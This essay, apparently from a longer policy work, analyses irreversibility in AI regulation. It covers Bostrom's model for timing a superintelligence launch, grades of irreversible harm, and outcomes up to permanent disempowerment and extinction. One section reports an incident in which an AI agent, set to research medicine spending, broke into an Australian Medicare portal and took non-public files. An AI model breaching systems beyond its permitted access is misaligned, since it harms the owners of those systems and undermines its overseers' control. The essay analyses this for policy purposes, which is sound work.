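If a government makes power companies replace their coal plants, the companies can't get the money back, but if the plants keep running, their gases may stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Regulators then face what Sunstein calls "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A precaution can also create a new danger, as when a country that gives up fossil fuels comes to depend on nuclear power. Sunstein had already warned in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm.

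American courts faced the same problem when they still presumed that environmental damage was irreparable. They made an exception for cases where an injunction would itself do irreparable damage. If a judge blocked a logging road, for instance, nobody could remove diseased trees, and the infection might spread through national forests.

Both sides of the climate case can appeal to option value, so it doesn't settle the case by itself. The American judge Richard Posner argued that modest emission cuts now would give us the option of slowing warming more cheaply later. Others concluded that governments should hold back, since unspent money also keeps options open. The economist Anthony Fisher thought the argument could go either way in the abstract. Sunstein compares how large and how likely the losses are on each side, and judges that the danger from warming justifies the irreversible spending.

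The climate case is relatively easy because precaution mostly costs money. A society that spends too much on cutting emissions is poorer for a while, but it can earn the money back. Delaying a life-saving technology is an irreversible loss for the people who die before it arrives.

### Bostrom's timing model

If advanced AI would cure fatal diseases, some people will die of them during any delay, and a later cure won't bring them back. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction, argues against long delays on this basis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. A world without superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

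Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, new medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

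(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the falling risk saves more expected years of life than the deaths during the wait cost. These are some of the resulting waits:

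| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast, and nearly pointless if it is very slow. The best wait also depends on how people value the future. Discounting later years of life at 3% a year, for example, raises it from zero to 29 years when the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year.

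Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. In a more detailed version of the model, the best policy is therefore often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

The model overstates how many people die during a delay because it assumes a constant death rate of about 2.5% a year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people are not yet old. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the actual rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to about ten years, even if that rate rises slowly as today's population ages. Bostrom's framework can therefore support a long delay even for someone who cares only about people now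 alive.

### Replies to Bostrom

Most critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* attacked its exclusion of future generations. In the comments on the online version, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics, and that working out what one view implies is useful if the right view has several parts.

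Even a little concern for later generations changes the results a lot. Another reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6%, compared with 19% at Bostrom's date, and the people making the sacrifice would still have an average life expectancy of 1,008 years.

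Another objection in the same discussion concerns a footnote in which Bostrom treats the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, even though about 240 million people would survive in the second case and could rebuild. The model therefore omits the difference that an account of irreversibility should measure. Bostrom answered that the 97% threshold concerns only life expectancy and doesn't mean that such a risk is "acceptable". The correction is fair, but it limits what the threshold can contribute to a policy decision.

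Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a small chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. A vote would show what people want, but those who die during the delay would also suffer a loss they might not have agreed to.

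These replies weaken Bostrom's numbers more than his main point, that delay has victims. Binder (2021) modeled the same choice earlier, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so a company's willingness to go ahead is poor evidence that the gamble is good for everyone else.

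### The same grades for both sides

A fair comparison applies the same grade of irreversibility to the delay and to the catastrophe it might prevent. Suppose the choice is between launching superintelligence now and a year later, and the feared catastrophe is human extinction.

| Grade | A year's delay | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration cost | No spending can bring back the dead | No spending can bring back the dead |
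| Recovery time | The technology arrives a year late, but the dead never return | No recovery |
| Loss of options | Society can still launch, wait longer or change its plans | Nobody is left to choose |
| Uniqueness | Each victim is irreplaceable, but humanity continues | Each victim is irreplaceable, and humanity ends |

Deaths caused by precaution and human extinction are equally irreversible when measured by restoration cost, and differ only in size. Extinction is far worse when measured by recovery time or loss of options. Uniqueness gives the first result if it applies to persons, since every person is unique, and the second if it applies to kinds.

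Whether a regulator delays a launch can depend on how it grades irreversibility. Suppose a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths and reduce the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. Among the 8 billion people now alive, that reduction would save 40 million lives on average. A regulator who went by restoration cost and counted only these deaths would launch now, because the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. That regulator would wait only if the delay reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points or more. A regulator who gave weight to keeping humanity's options open might well wait for the half-point reduction.

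There is good reason to measure irreversibility by the loss of options here. Restoration cost and recovery time add nothing to severity, which already includes every death on both sides. Only the loss of options gives a further reason for caution, because people who delay can still correct that decision. A regulator still has to count the 62 million deaths in full and ask whether a year's delay would produce enough knowledge or safety to be worth them.

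The 62 million is also an upper estimate, because it assumes that the launch would succeed and that the new medicine would reach everyone immediately. Bostrom notes, when discussing systems just short of superintelligence, that clinical trials and the spread of new treatments take time.

### Delays that are hard to end

This answer depends on the delay being temporary. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could last much longer than its supporters intended. Officials might extend it repeatedly, or a campaign for a pause might give the technology such a bad name that no government dared to allow it again. A strictly enforced international ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue.

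On Bostrom's assumptions, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent is a large expected loss. Suppose the risk from launching is 20%, a launch therefore gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and a pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, the pause would have to reduce the risk from 20% to about 16% just to make up for the chance that the launch never happens.

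A lasting ban is less final than extinction, since a later government could lift it. The danger is greater if enforcing the ban requires a system of control that people can't remove. Bostrom warns that a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. In that case the precaution itself might permanently disempower people, with human rulers in control rather than an AI system.

The pauses that are easiest to end also tend to gain the least time. A leading company's pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. A worldwide pause could last longer, but with more risk that nobody would end it. A reasonable compromise may be for the leading countries to agree on a pause of fixed length and have inspectors confirm that the largest computing centers are idle.

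Delay can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of operating an existing AI model, which builds up each month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts but prolongs the first. Bostrom also worries that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, making progress afterwards sudden and harder to control. A pause that did not restrict these improvements could make a later launch less reversible than an earlier one.

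### Who pays for the delay

According to Sunstein, the burden of keeping society's options open may also fall mostly on those least able to bear it. Poor countries stand to gain the most from limits on climate change, yet they can't easily afford strict limits on their own emissions. Genetic engineering carries some irreversible risks, but its benefits are likely to be greatest in poor countries, so a ban would hurt them most.

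Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier AI launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose if the launch goes wrong. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor a shorter delay. Bostrom answers the possible objection that the old have already had their share of life by citing a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, which asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month.

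The argument assumes that the worst off would receive the new medicine. In the online discussion, one reader doubted this and suggested that only billionaires might live for 1,400 years. If a tenth of people received the treatment and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and by Bostrom's test a launch would be worthwhile at any risk below 77%. But if the other nine-tenths gained nothing else from the technology, any risk would make them worse off. This conflict doesn't show up in the average, so anyone who defends an early launch on behalf of the poor also needs a credible plan for sharing its benefits.

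A government that delays AI can reduce the harm to people who are waiting by also spending on ordinary medicine, although medical progress has been slow and would not help everyone in time. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would make longer delays sensible. He estimates that if doctors could soon slow age-related decline by 90%, 50 years of extra safety research would add no more to people's risk of death than a wait of under ten years does now.

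### Richer and better-informed successors

Sunstein adds two more qualifications to the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. The first is that later generations will almost certainly be richer and know more than we do. The economist Thomas Schelling concluded from the expected growth in wealth that it makes no sense for present generations to pay for the problems of future ones. Expensive precautions might leave those generations with less money to deal with the damage. Both points favor waiting before taking costly action against climate change, though Sunstein cautions that waiting may leave later decision-makers with much less flexibility.

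The knowledge and wealth of later generations are reasons for different AI policies. If later generations will know more, that is a reason to delay the launch of AI and leave it to them. If they will be richer, that is a reason not to spend too much on their behalf, but only if they can use their wealth to repair the harm. Money helps after a flood or a financial crisis, but it would be useless after extinction, and people might not control it after permanent disempowerment.

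The comparison with climate policy also fails because different people benefit from waiting. People who postpone emission cuts save money and leave their descendants with the damage, whereas those who postpone superintelligence give up possible benefits themselves and leave their descendants with a safer choice. Schelling's point about who should make sacrifices therefore counts against a long delay, even though the prospect of better-informed successors supports it.

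### The value of binding oneself

Sunstein's second qualification is that flexibility is sometimes worth less than a firm commitment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Constitutions similarly bind later governments, and a country may deter an attack by committing itself to respond. Sunstein suggests that regulators might pay to bind themselves against short-sightedness, weakness of will and pressure from interest groups. He calls the value of such commitments "precommitment value".

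Before a launch, an AI company can easily promise to stop if a test shows that its system is dangerous. By the time the result arrives, the company may have spent billions and be only weeks ahead of a rival, so the promise may be hard to keep. Bostrom points out that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change their plans. A binding rule to stop after a failed test removes the option of ignoring the result but keeps the benefit of learning from it.

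People may also need to commit in advance to ending a delay. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. If the people in charge are healthy and comfortable, they may see little reason to launch this year, and their successors may feel the same. One reader argued that the timing model has the same defect, because each year it would recommend the same three-year wait. This is wrong if safety research keeps making progress, because the risk falls and the remaining wait gets shorter each year. Repeated delay is a real problem if progress stops, or if each new group of officials demands a lower risk than the last.

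In Gan's model, a regulator makes two commitments. It promises to cap the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI, and to delay each stage of development by at most 12 months. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so it may take up to 30. A lab that puts all its computing power into safety research needs at least 17.2 months to make the most advanced model safe enough to meet the cap.

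The promises conflict if safety research is less productive than expected. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of nothing but safety research would be too little. Gan draws these figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much safety such research produces. A regulator should therefore decide in advance which promise to break. Exceeding the ceiling risks an irreversible loss of control, while missing the deadline means more deaths from delay and may let a less careful rival launch first.

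## Which AI outcomes call for special caution

A regulator weighing the risk of losing control of AI against a longer wait for its benefits needs to know which losses deserve more caution than their size alone justifies. The answer depends on which of the four grades of irreversibility the regulator uses, and applying all four to the same outcomes makes the differences easiest to see.

### A breach that people could correct

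The mildest outcome has already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI research team asked an AI agent to look into public spending on medicine. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the agent tried different techniques to get the information and broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public files.

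Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The breach happened early on June 19. OpenAI had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of runs by its agents. On September 10, it emailed the public address for security tips at the agency that runs Medicare. Agency staff found the email the next day, and repairs were under way by September 14. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

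Australian officials learned of the breach 12 weeks late, but the delay seems to have done little damage because the portal held no sensitive information. If the agent had copied patient records, nothing could have made them secret again. The agency could still have fixed the security flaw, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese could still have ordered the urgent review of AI incidents that he announced in September.

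### Eight outcomes on four scales

The other seven outcomes are types of event:

- a single death caused by an AI product
- the lasting loss of an occupation's skills, after AI has taken over the work and the last experts have retired
- a mass-casualty attack, such as the release of an engineered disease, that society survives
- a long infrastructure collapse, in which power, communications and supply chains fail for decades
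- an entrenched dictatorship, whose rulers use AI to police and run a large country so that their subjects can't remove them
- permanent disempowerment
- extinction

Restoration cost rates Low if an ordinary budget covers the repair, Medium if repair is very expensive or incomplete, and High if much of the loss would remain however much people spent. Recovery time rates Low below ten years, Medium up to a century, and High beyond that. Loss of options depends on how well the affected society can still correct mistakes, and rates High if it no longer can. Uniqueness rates High if the loss includes something with no adequate substitute.

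The ratings for restoration cost and uniqueness cover everything lost, including each person who dies, while those for recovery time and the ability to correct apply to society as a whole. An asterisk marks a rating based on assumption.

| Outcome | Restoration cost | Recovery time | Loss of the ability to correct | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Low: a software repair | Low: repairs began within days of the warning | Low: officials can fix the portal and change the rules | Low: no sign of deleted data |
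| Single death | High: nothing brings the person back | Low*: society carries on | Low*: the company can change the product | High: nobody else is that person |
| Loss of an occupation's skills | Medium*: people can relearn much of the work | Medium*: training new experts takes decades | Medium*: few people can spot the AI's mistakes | Medium*: records preserve part of the skill |
| Mass-casualty attack | High: the dead do not return | Medium*: rebuilding takes decades | Low*: government and science still work | High: each victim is irreplaceable |
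| Infrastructure collapse | High*: many people die before the repairs | Medium*: rebuilding takes decades | Medium*: people are free to rebuild but lack the means | High*: each victim is irreplaceable |
| Entrenched dictatorship | High*: its victims do not return | High*: it could outlast a century | High*: subjects cannot remove the rulers | High*: each victim is irreplaceable |
| Permanent disempowerment | High: those who want control back cannot get it | High: no recovery, by definition | High: by definition | High*: nothing replaces self-government |
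| Extinction | High: nobody is left to restore anything | High: no recovery | High: nobody is left to correct anything | High: humanity has no substitute |

A reasonable hypothesis is that even a single death rates High on restoration cost and uniqueness, that the rating for recovery time depends on the chosen horizon, and that the ability to correct best separates the last three outcomes from the rest.

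### One death and eight billion

Restoration cost and uniqueness have the same rating as each other in every row. Both are High whenever anyone dies, so one death is rated the same as extinction on both.

Measuring uniqueness by kinds of thing instead of by persons would separate the two, because one death would then rate Low. But the mass-casualty attack would also fall to Low, and the loss of an occupation's skills would rise to High if the craft had died out everywhere. Losing a craft would then call for special caution more than an attack that killed millions would, which is hard to accept even if severity is counted separately.

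Restoration cost can also distinguish one death from extinction if it measures the total loss left after repair, but then it measures the same thing as severity.

### Moving the horizon

With a horizon of 100 years, recovery time separates the last three outcomes from the others as well as the ability to correct does, but a much shorter or longer horizon would divide them differently. Suppose the loss of skills, the attack and the collapse would each take about 50 years to overcome, and the dictatorship would last 300. If a High rating means that recovery takes longer than the horizon, six of the eight outcomes rate High on a ten-year horizon, three on a 100-year horizon, and only disempowerment and extinction on a 1,000-year horizon.

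Extinction and permanent disempowerment are the exceptions to this part of the hypothesis because they rate High on every horizon. A regulator concerned only with those two outcomes could use recovery time without choosing a horizon. For disempowerment, though, this works only because the outcome is defined as permanent. A regulator assessing a system that people might be unable to remove would have to guess in advance whether people would regain control in 300 years or never.

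The ratings also depend on whose recovery counts. If recovery time were measured for the victims instead of society, every outcome involving a death would rate High, and this scale would have the same defect as restoration cost.

### Who can still put things right

The last three outcomes rate High when judged by the ability to correct, which doesn't require choosing a time horizon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

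They class AI surveillance that gives authoritarian rulers control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, so the row for dictatorship includes both categories. A dictatorship in one country rates High for its subjects, but people elsewhere can still correct their own mistakes and might help to bring it down. Dictators also depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. The High rating is based on the assumption that AI has replaced enough of these people that refusals no longer threaten the regime.

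The infrastructure collapse is harder for the hypothesis to explain, because it could destroy people's ability to correct mistakes even if nobody took power. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a society may keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to get them where they are needed. If communications fail, repair crews can't coordinate, and the failure lasts longer. A bad enough collapse would rate High, and nobody could say exactly where Medium ended. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse without eventual recovery is possible but extremely unlikely, which partly supports the Medium rating.

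Rating outcomes one at a time can also hide a gradual loss. If one occupation loses its skills, people in related occupations can probably still notice when the AI system goes wrong, but there may be nobody left to do so if doctors, auditors and grid operators all lose theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organizations that have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but can't because nothing else can do its work. Enough Medium losses of this kind could add up to permanent disempowerment, so a regulator needs to watch total dependence on AI as well as each new use.

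Finally, a person who dies can no longer correct anything. A single death rates Low only because the rating describes society's ability to correct its mistakes. Rating society is defensible because severity already counts what the victim lost, and society's ability to correct itself protects everyone from the next mistake. But it is still a choice about how to describe the loss, the kind Sunstein warned about.

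With these qualifications, the third part of the hypothesis holds. The boundary is blurred around dictatorship and collapse, and fairly sharp everywhere else.

### What a high rating could justify

A regulator could respond to a High rating with an irreversibility premium, a fixed limit on acceptable risk, or maximin. Large enough benefits can outweigh a premium, but a fixed limit rules out any option that exceeds it, whatever its benefits.

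A premium suits losses that people can estimate. Suppose a group of hospitals could save $50 million a year by letting AI read all its scans, and that $5 million a year would keep enough radiologists in training to take over if the system failed. The group can judge whether being able to return to radiologists is worth $5 million a year. If ending the training saved enough money, the savings would outweigh the premium, which seems right when the loss is limited to one occupation's skills.

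Accepting a higher risk in return for higher benefits seems less appropriate when the risk is permanent disempowerment. That trade relies on an estimate of the benefits, and after disempowerment nobody could act on the discovery that the estimate was too high. A fixed limit on the risk removes the temptation to justify more risk by promising greater benefits.

Such a limit has to cover the total risk. A 0.1% chance of extinction each year adds up to about 9.5% over a century. If 20 companies each ran a separate 0.1% risk, the total would be about 2% a year. Recoverable harms add up too, but people can tighten the limit after the first few, which they can't do after extinction.

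A limit on losses also affects which safeguards are useful. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model the harm from an AI agent as the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how far it spreads. They prove that only prevention can satisfy a limit on the most extreme irreversible losses, however much is spent on monitoring and repair.

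The proof depends mainly on the assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing something that nobody can undo, and the limit is one in 10,000, then an alarm that sounds afterwards leaves the chance at one in 1,000. Taking away the agent's permission to act can reduce it. But a company can sometimes hold an action until a person approves it, and that kind of review is also prevention. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach, which was probably soon enough for a set of statistics files but would have been too late for an irreversible act.

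The main weakness of a fixed limit is that somebody has to compare it with a probability. If estimates of the risk run from 1% to 50%, nobody can show whether a project meets a limit of 0.1%, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Regulators will stop nearly everything, perhaps for many years, if companies must show that they are under the limit, but very little if regulators must show that companies are over it.

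### Why permanence does not lead to maximin

Maximin ranks policies by how bad their worst outcomes are, and permanence is only one thing that can make an outcome bad. The rule can seem suited to irreversible harm because it needs no probabilities, but it doesn't always favor avoiding permanent losses. Suppose the worst result of one policy is the permanent loss of a craft, a harm of 5 units, and the worst result of another is a ten-year famine, a harm of 500. Under maximin, the first policy is better, even though it risks the permanent loss. None of Rawls's conditions for using the rule requires the harm to be permanent either.

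Maximin also gives no weight to the best reason for treating irreversible steps differently, which is that people may learn something before taking them. In the two-period deployment example, a company that waits for its tests and deploys only a benign system gains 10 units or nothing, while a company that never deploys always gets nothing. The worst outcome is the same, so maximin ranks a pause for testing and a permanent ban equally. If the tests might pass a harmful system, the worst result of waiting is a loss of 30 units, and maximin ranks the ban higher.

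In other cases it provides no guidance. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, imagines an official who asks which policy would rule out the worst possible pandemic. None would, although some would make it much less likely. Similarly, if advanced AI were banned, people could still wipe themselves out with engineered diseases, so human extinction would be the worst possible outcome with or without the ban.

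### Sunstein's objections

Gardiner's version of maximin avoids some of these problems because it applies only when people care little about what they give up. Sunstein objects that this makes the rule almost trivial. If avoiding a possible catastrophe cost $1, everyone would pay without needing a principle. In real disputes, precaution requires large sacrifices. A society that eliminated the worst cases from AI would also lose extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Eliminating the worst cases from pandemics might require everyone to stay at home indefinitely.

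Maximin also creates a problem for a society that faces many dangers. Suppose 20 hazards could each be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, while 20 others would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, and some of those have a 90% chance of happening. Maximin favors heavy spending on the possible catastrophes, but removing even one of them might leave the society with no money to address the disasters that are very likely to happen.

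Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for people with unlimited aversion to risk, since following it would mean sacrificing almost anything to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein replies that this example gives a probability, and maximin is meant for cases without one. The objection does have force when people know the range in which the probability falls. If the chance of a disaster is known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%, ignoring how small it is looks unreasonable.

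Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that probabilities are ever missing, because people's choices reveal what they believe the odds to be. Sunstein replies that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, but those figures wouldn't be a sound basis for policy.

Sunstein thinks the choice to follow maximin should depend on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and on what people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often estimate both roughly without any probabilities. Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he names AI as one possible case.

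Some precautions against AI risk sacrifice much more than others. A permanent ban on advanced systems would give up most of the benefits, including treatments for people who would otherwise die. A rule that no company may let a model train its successor without supervision might delay progress by some months. The ban clearly fails Gardiner's condition about forgone gains, but the supervision rule comes fairly close to meeting it. An argument based on the worst case is therefore much better suited to narrow restrictions on the most dangerous steps than to a ban.

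### Which threats are credible

Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic is harder to apply than it sounds, because a threat can seem credible to careful people and later turn out to be minor. Gardiner's examples included genetically modified crops as well as climate change, and Sunstein remarks that the crops example now looks badly out of date.

Phillips-Robins argues that a plausibility test also requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not be. Setting the plausibility thresholds correctly requires numbers, and anyone who has them might as well do a cost-benefit analysis.

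People can judge whether a threat is credible without a precise probability, by examining how it would happen. A doctor can see that a lump needs a biopsy without knowing the chance of cancer to within a factor of ten. For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at each step: that a system could do serious harm, that the harm would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that recovery would be impossible. A threat with some evidence for every step is more credible than one with strong evidence for the first step and none for the last. This method can help people decide whether to take a threat seriously, but not how much to spend on it.

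### How far informed people disagree

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone vary widely, even among people who work on the problem. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), Irving puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

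The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's estimate and objects that no data support such figures, which make a wild claim sound scientific and authoritative. Nobody can derive these numbers from past frequencies, and they are easily distorted. Shendruk restates the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. Irving's figure has no stated deadline, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

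People may agree about policy without agreeing on how large the risk is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both favor this.

### Does a full calculation make irreversibility redundant?

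An economist might argue that irreversibility needs no separate adjustment. A full expected-value calculation covers every future year, so it already counts how long a harm lasts. If it also includes the decisions people will face later, it counts the options they lose. Adding a further penalty for irreversibility would then count the same loss twice.

This objection is right when the probabilities and losses can be estimated well. Once the calculations for recovery time and for deployment over two periods were complete, there was no reason to add a premium for irreversibility. The hospital group with the $5 million training program is in roughly this position, since it can estimate how often such systems fail and what a failure would cost. For most losses of skill and nearly all product accidents, a regulator who does the calculation properly doesn't need to consider irreversibility separately.

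Phillips-Robins gives the best reason for extending the objection to catastrophes. Officials have to choose, even if they choose to do nothing, and every choice amounts to a bet. An official who approves a policy that would gain 10 units but risk losing 1,000 is betting that the chance of the loss is below about 1%. Officials make such bets even when they refuse to name a probability, so they might as well state their estimates and try to improve them.

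But a calculation is often called full when it isn't. Sienicki and Sienicki separate permanent losses that follow a catastrophe from those that happen without one:

chance of a permanent loss = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it proves permanent + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, a fifth of catastrophes would be permanent, and there is a 3% chance that people gradually lose control of AI without any catastrophe. The total risk of permanent harm is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.03, or 5%. An analyst who considered only catastrophes would report 2% and miss more than half of the risk. Asking whether people could still correct each outcome is a good way to find such omissions, even for someone who intends to include everything in the calculation.

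Expected losses are also hard to estimate when extreme outcomes are possible. Phillips-Robins uses an IPCC estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a 90% chance of causing between two and five degrees of warming, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. If the possibilities follow a bell curve, warming above six degrees is very unlikely, but if extreme results are more common than a bell curve allows, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1%. Both curves fit the estimate, but they imply very different expected losses. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under some assumptions the expected loss becomes infinite. Setting a maximum loss, such as the value of human survival, avoids this, but the expected loss then depends heavily on the maximum chosen.

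Very small probabilities can also dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million and removing a one-in-a-billion chance is worth $600,000, yet hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart. Phillips-Robins therefore wants officials to start with the numbers but also to give a convincing argument in words whenever the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

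The case for special caution should consider whether people could correct the mistake. Phillips-Robins treats catastrophes and extinction together, because policies against one usually help against the other and often only the numbers differ. That is reasonable for choosing safeguards, but it leaves out that people can revise a wrong estimate after a catastrophe they survive and can't after extinction.

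This difference matters most when some credible probabilities would justify a precaution and others wouldn't. Suppose a delay would cause a loss of 5 units, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200, and the delay would reduce the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth of its present value. If that chance is 50%, the delay prevents an expected loss of 10 units and is worthwhile. If it is 10%, the delay prevents an expected loss of only 2 units and isn't. The break-even point is 25%, and nobody has evidence precise enough to show whether the true chance is above or below it. If the delay caused a loss of only 1 unit, it would be worthwhile at either probability, and the disagreement about the odds wouldn't matter. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even comparison when people know only a range.

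When the estimates don't settle whether to delay, either choice may be a mistake. If people delay and the chance of catastrophe turns out to be 10%, they have lost 3 units and can stop delaying. If they go ahead and the chance was 50%, there may be nobody left to change course. A defender of the redundancy objection can count the ability to change course as an option value, but that requires estimating what people will learn and when, which is no more reliable than the estimate of the catastrophe itself. We don't need any of these figures to know that a later government could end a delay and that nobody could reverse an extinction. That is a reason to wait when the calculation is close, but not when the delay would lose far more than it saves at every credible probability, or when it would be so hard to end that it might become permanent too.
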